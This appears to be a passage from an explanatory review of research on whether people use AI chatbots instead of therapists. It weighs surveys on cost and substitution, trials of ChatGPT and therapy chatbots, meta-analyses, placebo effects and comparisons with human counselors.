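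Ueda found little sign that cost drives people to chatbots. After adjustment for age, symptoms and other factors, respondents with household incomes under $40,000 had nearly the same odds of using AI weekly for mental health as those with incomes of $125,000 or more (odds ratio 1.01, plausible range 0.70 to 1.45). People outside the labor force, including students, homemakers and the unemployed, had about half the odds of weekly use of people in it.

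However, income is only a rough guide to what a person would pay for therapy. Someone on a very low income may have Medicaid, while someone earning $70,000 may face a deductible of several thousand dollars. Insurance status is a better guide. KFF found that uninsured adults were twice as likely as insured ones to use AI for mental health, and this remains the best statistical evidence that cost matters, even though it isn't adjusted for age.

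A more direct test comes from *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (Park, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 1,155 university students and 651 other American adults. Participants rated therapists and generative AI on the same twelve qualities, including affordability and emotional support, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they intended to use each one regularly for their mental health. The researchers then looked for the ratings that best predicted those intentions, keeping only predictors that held up when they repeated the analysis on many random subsets of the data.

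The researchers found no reliable link between thinking therapy unaffordable and intending to use AI, a link one would expect if cost drove people to chatbots. Thinking therapy affordable was the strongest predictor of intending to see a therapist, among both the adults and the students. The best predictor of intending to use AI was the belief that it could offer emotional support (and, among the students, help with relationships), while doubts about its reliability put people off. Adults who thought AI affordable were no more likely to intend to use it, and students who thought so were slightly less likely.

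Park measured intentions rather than behavior, and nearly everyone may regard AI as cheap, in which case the rating could not separate users from non-users. Still, the results fit well with the rest of the evidence. High prices keep many people away from therapists, but only some of those people turn to a chatbot, and many people who could afford a therapist use chatbots too. People also cite cost as a reason for using sources other than AI. In another KFF poll, Presiado and colleagues found that 17% of people who got health information from social media gave lack of a regular provider or the cost of one as a major reason, a share similar to that among AI users.

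### Do users see therapists less often?

Ueda asked 511 people who used AI for mental health at least weekly, and who had ever seen a mental health professional, whether they had seen professionals less, more or about as often since they began using AI.

| Group | People | Less often | About the same | More often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All who had ever been in care | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
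| In care now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| In care only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |
| Other AI users | 428 | 24.1% | 61.2% | 14.7% |

The 28% in the first row who cut back on therapy is a share of only those weekly AI users who had ever seen a professional, and excludes the 127 who never had. Of all 638 weekly users, 22.7% went less often, 45.9% about as often and 11.4% more often, while 19.9% had never been in care. Decreases were twice as common as increases, but most users reported neither.

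Current patients reported more increases than decreases, but this group excludes anyone who stopped therapy altogether after discovering ChatGPT, because those people are now past patients. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot goes well with ongoing therapy. For the same reason, the 34.8% among past patients is bound to look high. The combined row avoids this problem.

Past patients' answers are also hard to interpret. Of the 339, 29 said they saw professionals more often since starting to use AI, although none was seeing one when they answered. They may have had extra sessions that then ended, or misread the question. Many of the 192 who answered "about the same" perhaps had no appointments before or after they started using AI. Someone who finished therapy in 2019, for example, had no sessions to cut when ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

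Half of the heavy users said they saw professionals less, but there were only 83 heavy users. If the decline is real, heavy chatbot use may have caused it, or losing a therapist may have given people more reason to spend an hour a day talking to a chatbot.

The answers don't suggest that money caused the decreases. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 25% said they now went less often, compared with 22% of those with $125,000 or more. The share was highest, at 34%, among those with $75,000 to $124,000. Each income band had so few people that these differences could easily be due to chance.

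### Why the figures cannot show that chatbots caused the change

Ueda asked only AI users whether they see a therapist less often than before they used AI, so there is no comparison group to show whether chatbots were the reason. Therapy usually ends because the patient is better, has moved or has used up the sessions the insurer will pay for. Suppose 100 people start using ChatGPT while in therapy, and 30 of them have finished therapy a year later. All 30 could correctly say that they see a therapist less often than before they used AI. If 30 of every 100 patients who never used a chatbot also finished that year, the chatbot made no difference. If only 20 did, the chatbot may have drawn away ten people.

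People also choose whether to use AI, and whatever led them to it may also have changed how often they see a therapist. The reported decreases and increases may therefore have nothing to do with AI. A woman who dislikes her therapist might try ChatGPT and then quit therapy, but she might have quit anyway. A man whose depression is getting worse might add both a chatbot and a second weekly session, and he would report going more often.

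The answers are also uncertain because respondents had to recall roughly when they began using AI and how often they saw a professional before then. Asking about the two together may have encouraged some to connect them. Ueda describes the answers as perceived changes for this reason.

The true amount of substitution could still be 22.7% or higher, because the question could not detect visits that people never booked. Someone who had never been in therapy, but would have made a first appointment if ChatGPT had not seemed good enough, is among the 19.9%. A former patient who relapsed and used the app instead of calling their old therapist would probably answer "about the same". These may be the most important cases, because they involve a whole course of treatment.

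Ueda's questions about attitudes give some reason to doubt that people are giving up therapists in large numbers. Respondents rated seeking help from a professional about 1.7 points higher than seeking it from AI on a seven-point scale, a very large gap (*d* = 1.2). In a separate half of the sample, who imagined having suicidal thoughts, the gap was 2.0 points. People who used AI thought better of it than non-users did, but they thought just as well of human counselors. Heavy users, however, rated AI about as highly as a human professional for general mental health concerns.

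### Do people follow up with a professional?

In KFF's poll, 42% of those who had used AI for mental health said they followed up with a mental health professional. Among those who had used it for physical health, 58% said they followed up with a doctor or other provider. The poll included only 234 people who had used AI for mental health, so the 42% could be off by about 8 points in either direction.

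The 58% who did not follow up on mental health cannot all be counted as people who gave up care for a chatbot, because KFF's report does not give their reasons. Some presumably had a question about sleep and got a good answer, some could not afford to follow up, and some never meant to. Only about half of American adults with a mental illness get treatment in a year, and many of KFF's users presumably had no illness, so a follow-up rate of 42% is not obviously low. The 42% is also not proof that chatbots lead people to see therapists, since some of those users would already have had an appointment.

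KFF found that 7% of all adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care, or about 44% of those who had used it for mental health. Nobody knows whether the advice usually led them toward professional care or away from it.

Gallup asked more directly about replacing care. Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider in the past 30 days because of information or advice from AI. This is better evidence of substitution than a missing follow-up, because respondents named AI as the cause. But the figure covers all of medicine, where skipping a visit may be sensible, for a cold, for instance. Gallup published no separate figure for therapy.

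### Substitution or gap-filling?

Researchers disagree about whether people more often use chatbots to replace therapy or to supplement it, largely because they have studied different people. Drexel University (2026) reports a study of Reddit posts in which most users saw AI as a supplement to therapy. People who write about therapy on Reddit are probably more likely than most to have had it. Park and colleagues found that 30% of their national sample, but only 10% of their students, thought generative AI had a role as a "therapist substitute". Respondents were giving their views on what AI is for, so those who agreed had not necessarily replaced a therapist themselves.

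Health Tech World's *One in five young people rely on chatbots for health advice* reports that the researchers who ran the two American youth surveys suspect many teenagers and young adults use chatbots because there are too few professionals or because they cannot get to one. The researchers think others may simply be used to asking AI about everything. These are informed opinions that the surveys did not test.

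Even the share of users who have never had mental health care is uncertain. It was 20% among weekly users in Ueda's sample, which was unusually experienced with therapy. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that 61.0% of 354 people who used AI for emotional support had received mental health care at some point, which means 39% never had. At the time of the study, 18.6% were receiving care.

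The largest group in both studies, 53% of Ueda's weekly users and 42% of the 354, had been in care but no longer were. Much of the disagreement is about how to classify these people. A former patient who now talks to Gemini is filling a gap if she lost her insurance, substituting if she could easily go back, and doing neither if she has recovered and only wants to vent about work. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to ask her what she would do without the chatbot, and she could only guess.

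Only a minority of patients appear to replace a current therapist with a chatbot. Few people in any of these studies describe doing so, most current patients report no drop in visits, and most respondents still prefer a human. It is much less clear whether chatbots delay or prevent a first appointment or a return to therapy.

### What would settle the matter

There appears to be no published study that links people's use of general assistants to insurance claims or clinic records of their therapy visits. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in Psychological Science, is the nearest thing to long-term evidence. It followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. People who increased their use of chatbots for company later scored higher on a single-question measure of emotional isolation, and people who felt less connected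 on a broader measure went on to use chatbots more. The study did not track therapy, but therapy could easily follow the same pattern, with missed sessions leading to more chatbot use and more chatbot use leading to missed sessions. A survey taken at one moment could not show which came first.

An experiment could test whether access to a chatbot leads people to give up therapists. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes an experiment in general medicine that gave randomly selected patients access to a medical chatbot. Among patients who used it because they were offered it, the chance of a return visit within two weeks fell by 7 percentage points and the chance of leaving with a prescription fell by 27 points, while diagnostic tests became more common. The experiment did not cover psychotherapy, but the same method would work there.

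Since not everyone accepts such an offer, researchers divide the difference between the two groups by the difference in how many people used the chatbot:

effect per user = difference in average visits ÷ difference in share using the chatbot

Suppose an offer raises the share of people who discuss their mental health with a chatbot from 30% to 60%, and the group that got the offer makes 0.6 fewer therapy visits a year on average than the group that didn't. Dividing 0.6 by the 0.3 increase in use gives an average of two fewer visits a year for each person who used a chatbot this way because of the offer. This assumes the offer changes visits only by changing chatbot use.

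To test cost as well, researchers could recruit members of a health insurer and give a random half a free subscription to a general assistant, with a suggestion to try it for personal problems. A random half of each group would get vouchers that cut the price of therapy to, say, $10 a session. If cost drives people to chatbots, those with vouchers should use chatbots less. If chatbots replace therapists, people given the subscription should make fewer therapy visits, and the drop should be largest among those with vouchers, who can more easily afford therapy. Insurance claims would show how many visits people made, though participants would have to report any sessions they paid for in cash. A depression questionnaire every few months would show whether those who dropped sessions got worse.

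Such a trial would need more than 4,000 people per group to detect an average difference of 0.6 visits a year, if yearly visits have a standard deviation of 10. An ethics board might also object to steering people in distress toward an untested product, and would probably exclude people with suicidal thoughts, who are overrepresented among the heaviest users.

A cheaper option is to wait until an employer raises what its staff pay for therapy, then compare their chatbot use with that of staff at another employer where the price stays the same. If the share using chatbots for mental health rises from 20% to 30% at the first employer and from 20% to 26% at the second, the higher price accounts for about 4 of the 10 percentage points, provided that use would otherwise have grown by the same amount at both. This would test the claim about cost without anyone encouraging chatbot use.

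Either design would need a good measure of chatbot use. Insurance claims don't record it, and therapists often don't know about it. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of young people who sought mental health advice from a chatbot had told nobody. Of the 42 Belgian student users who were or had been in therapy, 35 had not told their therapist.

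## Are users better off than people who get no care?

Users are probably a little better off, at least for a few weeks, and the benefit is clearer for depression than for anxiety. The most direct evidence is one small trial, in which people who talked to ChatGPT for three weeks ended up with fewer symptoms of depression than people who did nothing. Much larger studies of the general public found no lasting benefit, but most of their participants weren't looking for help. Trials of therapy chatbots are more numerous and generally favorable, although their methods tend to exaggerate the benefit.

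### ChatGPT against no treatment

In the small trial, Kuta and colleagues compared ChatGPT with the therapy chatbot ChatMind. They randomly assigned 147 English-speaking adults to three groups, with 60 given ChatGPT, 44 given ChatMind, and 43 only answering questionnaires. They told the ChatGPT group to have three conversations a week for three weeks, each at least ten minutes long.

| Measure | ChatGPT against control (*d*) | ChatMind against control (*d*) |
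|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | −0.44 | −0.47 |
| Depression (second scale) | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | −0.27 | −0.37 |
| Well-being (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Only the PHQ-9 results were statistically significant. All the others also favored the chatbots, but with groups this small they could easily be due to chance.

The ChatGPT group improved by 2.5 points more than the control group on the PHQ-9. That average is below the 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues cite as the smallest change that matters to patients, though some people presumably gained much more and others nothing. Part of the difference came from the control group getting slightly worse. Its average score rose by about 0.6 points, while the ChatGPT group's fell by about 1.8.

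The researchers had not planned to compare ChatGPT with the control group. They adjusted the results of their planned tests of ChatMind for the number of tests they ran, but they did not adjust the ChatGPT results. ChatGPT's PHQ-9 result had a p-value of 0.02, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about 2% of the time if ChatGPT made no difference. But the researchers tested four outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would have a p-value this low by chance. A standard correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which here gives 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

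It is also odd that scores barely changed on the second depression scale, which measures how severe a person's depression is and how much it interferes with daily life. Kuta and colleagues suggest that chatbots may ease symptoms before they improve everyday functioning. That's plausible, but it's also plausible that the PHQ-9 result was partly luck.

Many participants also dropped out. According to the paper's text, 60% of the ChatGPT group completed the final questionnaire, while one of its tables implies 53%. The analysis included everyone who started, but used estimates based on the available data for those with missing answers. People who liked AI at the start were more likely to complete the final questionnaire, which could make the chatbots look more helpful than they were.

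Participants knew which group they were in, and many had come through advertisements or a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company. The researchers excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition, which makes the sample a reasonable match for people who use a chatbot because they have no care. However, these volunteers were not seeking treatment, and some may have had too few symptoms to improve much. The chatbot was GPT-4o, or a smaller version once users reached the free limit. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the trial cannot show how well newer models do.

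ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind, with a difference of 0.03 on the PHQ-9. The plausible range ran from a moderate advantage for ChatMind (0.46) to a moderate advantage for ChatGPT (0.39), so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from ChatMind's structured method. The groups also differed in how much of the program they completed. About 62% of the ChatGPT group finished all nine conversations, compared with 39% of the ChatMind group, who had to enter a promotional code before starting.

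### GPT-4 with and without instructions

A trial in Afghanistan suggests that a model's instructions can matter a great deal. For *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2025) recruited 60 Afghan women, nearly all of them students or graduates. The country had about one psychologist for every 340,000 people in 2016. A third of the women talked for an hour with GPT-4 without added instructions. Another third talked with GPT-4 instructed to act as a supportive listener, using simple, warm language, passing no judgment and not pressing for painful memories, while the rest waited. All the women filled in a 14-question scale of anxiety and depression, scored from 0 to 42, before the chat and again a week after it.

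| Group (20 women each) | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a supportive listener | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4 without instructions | 17.4 | 20.5 |
| Waitlist | 18.6 | 20.2 |

Women who talked to the supportive listener improved, and they did clearly better than the waitlist (*d* = 0.74). The trial gives no good reason to think that an hour with plain GPT-4 did either harm or good. Scores in that group worsened by 3.2 points, which was statistically significant, but the waitlist group's scores also worsened, by 1.7 points, and a gap of 1.5 points between two groups of 20 could well be chance. The women who talked to plain GPT-4 also happened to start with the lowest scores, and they finished level with the waitlist.

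The paper's example replies help explain the difference in results. When a woman wrote that she felt depressed, plain GPT-4 apologized, said it could not provide the help she needed and suggested she talk to a professional or someone she trusted. The supportive listener also recommended a professional, but it first acknowledged how she felt and then offered to keep talking.

Neither version was quite the product that the public uses, because the researchers connected to GPT-4 directly, without the ChatGPT app and its built-in instructions. The maker of a general assistant can change its instructions at any time, so a result for one month's version may not hold for the next. The chats also took place in January 2024, and researchers watched the logs to make sure each lasted at least 50 minutes.

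### Advice for people who weren't looking for treatment

The largest trials involve members of the public. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one with 2,302 people, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Participants chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and discussed a problem of their own with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group chatted with it about hobbies for the same length of time.

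Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group. Two to three weeks later, that difference had gone, and both groups were roughly back to their starting levels. By then, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Between 6% and 8% of people got noticeably worse on short screens for depression or anxiety, with similar rates whatever they had talked about.

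The trial compared discussing a personal problem with GPT-4o to having a friendly chat with it, and found that discussing the problem was no better for people. Both groups used the chatbot, so the trial did not compare AI advice with no AI at all. People who followed the advice gave higher ratings for how much better it had made them feel, by about one point on a five-point scale, than people who didn't follow it. But following the chatbot's suggestions about hobbies was associated with the same difference. A user's sincere report that ChatGPT helped with a problem is therefore weak evidence that talking about the problem is what helped.

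A second trial from the same group is more informative because it tested repeated conversations rather than just one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation and were surveyed a month later, which is close to a no-treatment control. The researchers altered the inner workings of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to make it warmer for some participants and colder for others. They also assigned some people to emotional and personal topics and others to political ones.

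Four weeks of conversations with a chatbot brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health. People grew more attached to warmer versions of the chatbot but did not find them more helpful. They rated emotional conversations as less helpful than political ones, by about 4 points out of 100, yet relied on the chatbot more after the emotional ones.

These results should lower expectations for the average person, but they are less informative about someone in distress. People who feel fine have little room to improve, and a chatbot that lifted the mood of one person in ten might leave the average almost unchanged. Kirk and colleagues also decided what people would talk about and when, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT after a panic attack chooses both the topic and the time.

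Later studies have mostly compared how well different kinds of chatbot work, so every participant used one. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people seek relationship advice from an AI model on five consecutive days, with or without access to personal information about them. People came to see the model as more competent and felt closer to it, mainly because of repeated use rather than the personal information. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial with 981 people that varied the chatbot's voice and the topics of conversation, but all nine groups used a chatbot. Neither design can show whether people would have been better off without one.

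### What happens when users stop

Researchers can also study the question by taking AI assistants away from people who use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. About half gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

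People who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations, half of what counts as a small effect. They also saw more people in person. In a survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state and general psychological well-being did not change measurably during the break or afterwards.

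Losing ChatGPT did not lower the participants' mood on average, but this is weak evidence about its value as emotional support, because most of them were not using it for that. For 84%, productivity was the most frequent use, and only 3.2% of the conversations that the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. If 5% of the participants had relied on ChatGPT for emotional support, and losing it had lowered their mood by half a standard deviation, the average would have fallen by only 0.025 standard deviations. The study was designed to detect effects of 0.3 or more.

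Recruitment probably also excluded the people who depended on the assistant most, since everyone had to be willing to give it up for $40 a week. The two-week group received $80 for finishing, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and fewer of its members dropped out (14% against 26%). The researchers adjusted for the uneven dropout and got similar results.

The loneliness result is relevant to people who use a chatbot for support, but it is hard to apply to them. Some participants replaced ChatGPT with other people, asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have nobody else to tell may not have that option. Two weeks without it might lead them to talk to others more or might leave them with nobody to confide in, and this experiment cannot show which.

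### Trials of therapy chatbots

Therapy chatbots have a better but uneven record. The most encouraging results come from Therabot, which uses a language model that experts adapted for therapy (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 2026). Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use Therabot for a month or join a waitlist (summarized in *The Digital Mirror*). Among participants with depression, depression scores fell over four weeks by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waitlist group. The researchers calculated a large effect (*d* of about 0.85). The difference of 3.5 points is just above the 3.3 that Kuta and colleagues treat as meaningful.

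A trial of Wysa in London found no difference between patients who had the app and those who didn't. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*, tested it with patients waiting for NHS Talking Therapies. They sought 480 participants but enrolled only 76, of whom 46 completed the follow-up. After 12 weeks, PHQ-9 scores had dropped by 2.6 points in both groups.

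The trial had so few patients that its result is compatible with Wysa making people anywhere from almost 3 points better off to more than 3 points worse off. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 2 points, so they cannot rule out a benefit they would have considered worthwhile. Both groups also had nearly six NHS therapy sessions on average during the 12 weeks, so the trial tested Wysa mostly as a supplement to therapy. The version they tested drew on a library of content that people had prepared in advance, which made it very different from ChatGPT.

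A Swedish trial tested two therapy chatbots that are closer to general assistants, because both ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) assigned 102 adults with social anxiety disorder to a chatbot that used cognitive behavioral therapy, one that used psychodynamic therapy, or a waitlist. Psychodynamic therapy looks for hidden feelings and recurring relationship patterns that may be keeping a problem going.

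After four weeks, the people using the chatbots had clearly improved (*d* = 0.79 for the psychodynamic chatbot and 0.72 for the cognitive behavioral one). But the waitlist group had also improved (*d* = 0.54), and neither chatbot was significantly better than waiting. A month later, the psychodynamic group was doing significantly better than the waitlist group (*d* = 0.65), while the cognitive behavioral group was not (*d* = 0.51). Each group had only about 34 people, so this difference between the two methods is weak evidence that one works better. People who also had ADHD or autism tended to do worse.

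In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave Flourish, a well-being app for students, to some of 486 students at three American colleges and kept the rest on a waitlist. Over six weeks, users reported somewhat more positive feelings (*d* = 0.33 at the end) and a larger drop in loneliness than the waitlist group, but depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Most of the significant results were only just statistically significant. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app, and a third advises it and owns shares.

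Flourish is designed to send users back to other people, for instance by suggesting that they compliment someone or have a meaningful conversation. This may explain the apparent conflict between the loneliness result and Zhao and colleagues' finding that people became less lonely when they *stopped* using AI. A general assistant could easily draw users away from other people by answering questions they might have asked a friend.

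### What the pooled results show

In a meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) pooled ten trials with 1,301 participants to get a more precise average effect. The chatbots reduced symptoms of depression (*d* = −0.40, with a plausible range from −0.62 to −0.17). Their average effect on anxiety was practically zero (*d* = −0.03), and the range was narrow enough to rule out more than a very small benefit.

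Eight of the ten trials tested an older kind of chatbot that chose its replies from prepared material, and only two tested chatbots that composed their own. Three trials put the control group on a waitlist, two gave it ordinary care, and five gave it a book or e-book. The −0.40 is therefore an average over several comparisons, only one of which is with no care.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) had too little evidence to reach a conclusion about chatbots built on language models. Across 15 studies from 2020 to 2025, scripted chatbots had a small but statistically significant effect on depression (0.27, where positive numbers mean improvement). The average for language models was higher, at 0.41, but its plausible range ran from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both substantial harm and very large benefit. The results for anxiety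 were not statistically significant for either kind.

Another meta-analysis does report benefits for anxiety. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* gives an effect of −0.28 in trials where the control group got no active treatment and −0.18 in trials where it got an alternative. The two meta-analyses differ on whether the effect is zero or small, but neither suggests that chatbots do much for anxiety, one of the main reasons people turn to them.

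### How much is expectation?

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 299 users of Ash, a therapy chatbot. Some of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI. Depression scores fell by a *d* of 0.93 in ten weeks, which sounds better than the result for Therabot. But the study had no control group, so we don't know how much scores would have fallen without Ash. Some drop was likely anyway, because the study admitted only people who scored at least 10 for depression or anxiety, and high scores tend to fall on retesting.

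Trials with a control group show how much this can matter.

| Chatbot | Measure | Change with the chatbot | Change without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Kuta and colleagues) | PHQ-9 points | 1.8 better | 0.6 worse |
| Therabot (Heinz and colleagues) | PHQ-9 points | 6.1 better | 2.6 better |
| Wysa (Meinert and colleagues) | PHQ-9 points | 2.6 better | 2.6 better |
| Psychodynamic chatbot (Hlynsson and colleagues) | Social anxiety, *d* | 0.79 better | 0.54 better |
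| Cognitive behavioral chatbot (Hlynsson and colleagues) | Social anxiety, *d* | 0.72 better | 0.54 better |
| Ash (Hull and colleagues) | PHQ-9, *d* | 0.93 better | No control group |

Comparison with a waitlist accounts for improvement over time, but not for the placebo effect, the benefit people get just from believing they are being treated. Hull and colleagues cite an estimated effect size of about 0.28 for placebo in digital treatments. If the placebo effect were the same in the ChatGPT trial by Kuta and colleagues, subtracting it would reduce ChatGPT's effect from 0.44 to 0.16, or about 0.9 points on the PHQ-9. This subtraction is crude, because the placebo estimate comes from different treatments and patients, but it shows that expectation could account for most of the result.

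Disappointment in the control group can also widen the gap. The only reward for joining that trial was access to the ChatMind app, and these participants had to wait three weeks for it. Some may have answered the second questionnaire a little more gloomily as a result, which would fit the small rise in their scores.

Researchers need a control group that also expects to benefit if they are to separate the effect of a treatment from the effect of expecting to improve. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* describes a trial that did this by comparing an AI therapy app with a digital workbook among 540 adults. A true placebo chatbot is harder to design because it would have to hold a convincing conversation without helping. The hobby chats in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues may be the closest anyone has come, and discussing real problems worked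 no better than discussing hobbies. In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to review how such trials handle this problem.

Improvement that comes from expectation can still be a benefit, though. The uninsured line cook from earlier would get no care at all without ChatGPT. If he feels better partly because he believes that talking to it will help, he still feels better, and a comparison with no treatment should count that. The role of expectation matters more to an insurer or a health service deciding what to pay for, because a workbook might produce the same hope at lower risk. But the part of the gap that comes from disappointment in the control group should not count, even for the cook, since nobody has put him on a waitlist.

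These trials can also hide a real benefit if people in the control group use ChatGPT or start therapy. Researchers can ask them not to use ChatGPT but can't easily stop them, because it is free. Kuta and colleagues did not tell participants to avoid starting therapy during the three weeks.

### What carries over to general assistants

The therapy chatbot trials support only a modest conclusion about general assistants, that conversation with a language model can probably ease symptoms of depression in some people. The Swedish chatbots used a model that was then available to anyone through Claude, and ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind in the one trial that compared them. At least some of the benefit may come from features that general assistants share, such as being available, replying patiently and prompting people to put their troubles into words.

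The effect sizes do not carry over to general chatbots, because the therapy chatbots were supported by additional software and human review. In the Swedish trial, one program kept track of the treatment plan and another checked every reply against the treatment method and safety rules before the participant saw it. Users could also flag a reply for a psychologist to review. Staff reviewed Therabot's conversations too. People who use a general assistant get none of this, and nothing ensures that each conversation will build on the last.

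Results for the older, scripted chatbots are the least applicable to general chatbots such as ChatGPT. They show that some people benefit from working through a set of exercises on a phone, but this would apply to ChatGPT only if users asked it for exercises and then did them.

Trials also leave out many of the people doctors would worry about most. The Wysa trial excluded people with suicidal thoughts or scores above 15 for depression or anxiety. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded people at substantial risk of suicide or with severe depression, and the Ash study excluded those with psychosis, serious addiction or active suicidal thoughts. These precautions were sensible, but suicidal thoughts are more common among the heaviest users of general assistants, so the average benefit in a trial may not apply to those users. Trials of this size would also probably miss rare, serious harm.

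*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* notes that people use self-guided mental health programs far less outside trials than in them. Kuta and colleagues emailed participants twice a week to remind them about the study. The typical Ash user sent about 51 messages a week during the first six weeks, but only between one and two a week over the next few months.

General assistants might do better here, because people already open them every day for other reasons and don't have to remember a separate app. People might also use them differently from trial participants, having many long conversations during a bad week and then none for two months. No trial has compared that pattern of use with no care. The ChatGPT trial lasted three weeks and had no follow-up, whereas an episode of depression often lasts for months.

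## How do chatbots compare with care from a professional?

No published trial appears to have compared a general chatbot with individual therapy from a licensed professional, so nobody knows whether the chatbot works as well. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (Kabrel, 2025) listed head-to-head trials among the evidence the field still lacked. The comparison groups listed in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a more recent review of chatbot trials among students, are waitlists, reading material, simple digital tools and other chatbots.

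The trials that come closest to this comparison tested chatbots against student counselors, group therapy, written feedback from therapists or a nurse hotline. The chatbots mostly did about as well as the human help, and in one large trial they did better. But the human help was often weak, and most of the trials were too small to show that the two were equally good. These trials offer little guidance to someone who has a good therapist and is thinking of switching to ChatGPT.

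### Copilot against student counselors

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, came closest to testing a general assistant against one-to-one human help. They randomly assigned 90 young adults in China with at least mild anxiety to a chatbot, a human counselor or no treatment. The chatbot was Microsoft's Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and instructed to act as a cognitive behavioral therapist. The counselors were ten undergraduates who had three months of training and worked under a licensed supervisor.

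Both treatment groups typed back and forth with their counselor for two hours a week over four weeks. The researchers told everyone that the counselor was an AI, including the people who were talking to a student. Any difference between the groups would therefore come from the conversations and not from what people expected of a human or a machine.

Anxiety scores on the GAD-7 fell by 3.6 points among people who talked to a student and 1.9 points among those who used the chatbot. Neither group finished significantly better off than the people who got no treatment. When the researchers left out the three people who had quit, the students' group did finish significantly better off than the untreated group. The chatbot group stopped improving after the first two weeks, while the students' group kept getting better. The students' group also rated the benefit higher, at 63.7 out of 75 compared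 with 54.0 for the chatbot group.

These results lean toward the humans, but they are weak evidence about how a current assistant compares with a real therapist. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the researchers switched the chatbot off between sessions, which removed constant access, one of the main reasons people like chatbots. The students were not licensed, and they had to imitate a machine, so their clients lost whatever comfort comes from knowing that a person is listening. The analysis was also exploratory and covered an anxious subgroup from a larger project.

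### Kai against group therapy

The largest comparison with human care tested Kai, a therapy chatbot that students in Israel used through WhatsApp or iMessage for 12 weeks. A second group attended 12 weekly sessions of group therapy with a licensed clinical psychologist, and a third joined a waitlist.

Two 2026 papers by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues almost certainly report the same trial, so treating them as separate trials would count the evidence twice. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in JAMA Network Open in April, reported on 995 students. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, published in npj Digital Medicine in July, reported on 977 and doesn't cite the April paper. Both describe the same three groups over the same period, with an average age of 23.1, and the difference of 18 students is spread across all three groups.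 The public registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), includes only one experiment with group therapy, and the study plan, Reichman University's *Effectiveness of Kai AI Companion for Student Wellbeing* (2025), called for 984 people in it.

In the main result, Kai reduced anxiety by about 2 points more on the GAD-7 than group therapy did. The July paper reports the average scores behind this difference.

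| Measure and group | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (GAD-7), Kai | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), group therapy | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7), waitlist | 7.5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), Kai | 7.6 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), group therapy | 8.2 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Depression (PHQ-9), waitlist | 7.9 | 8.9 | 8.8 |

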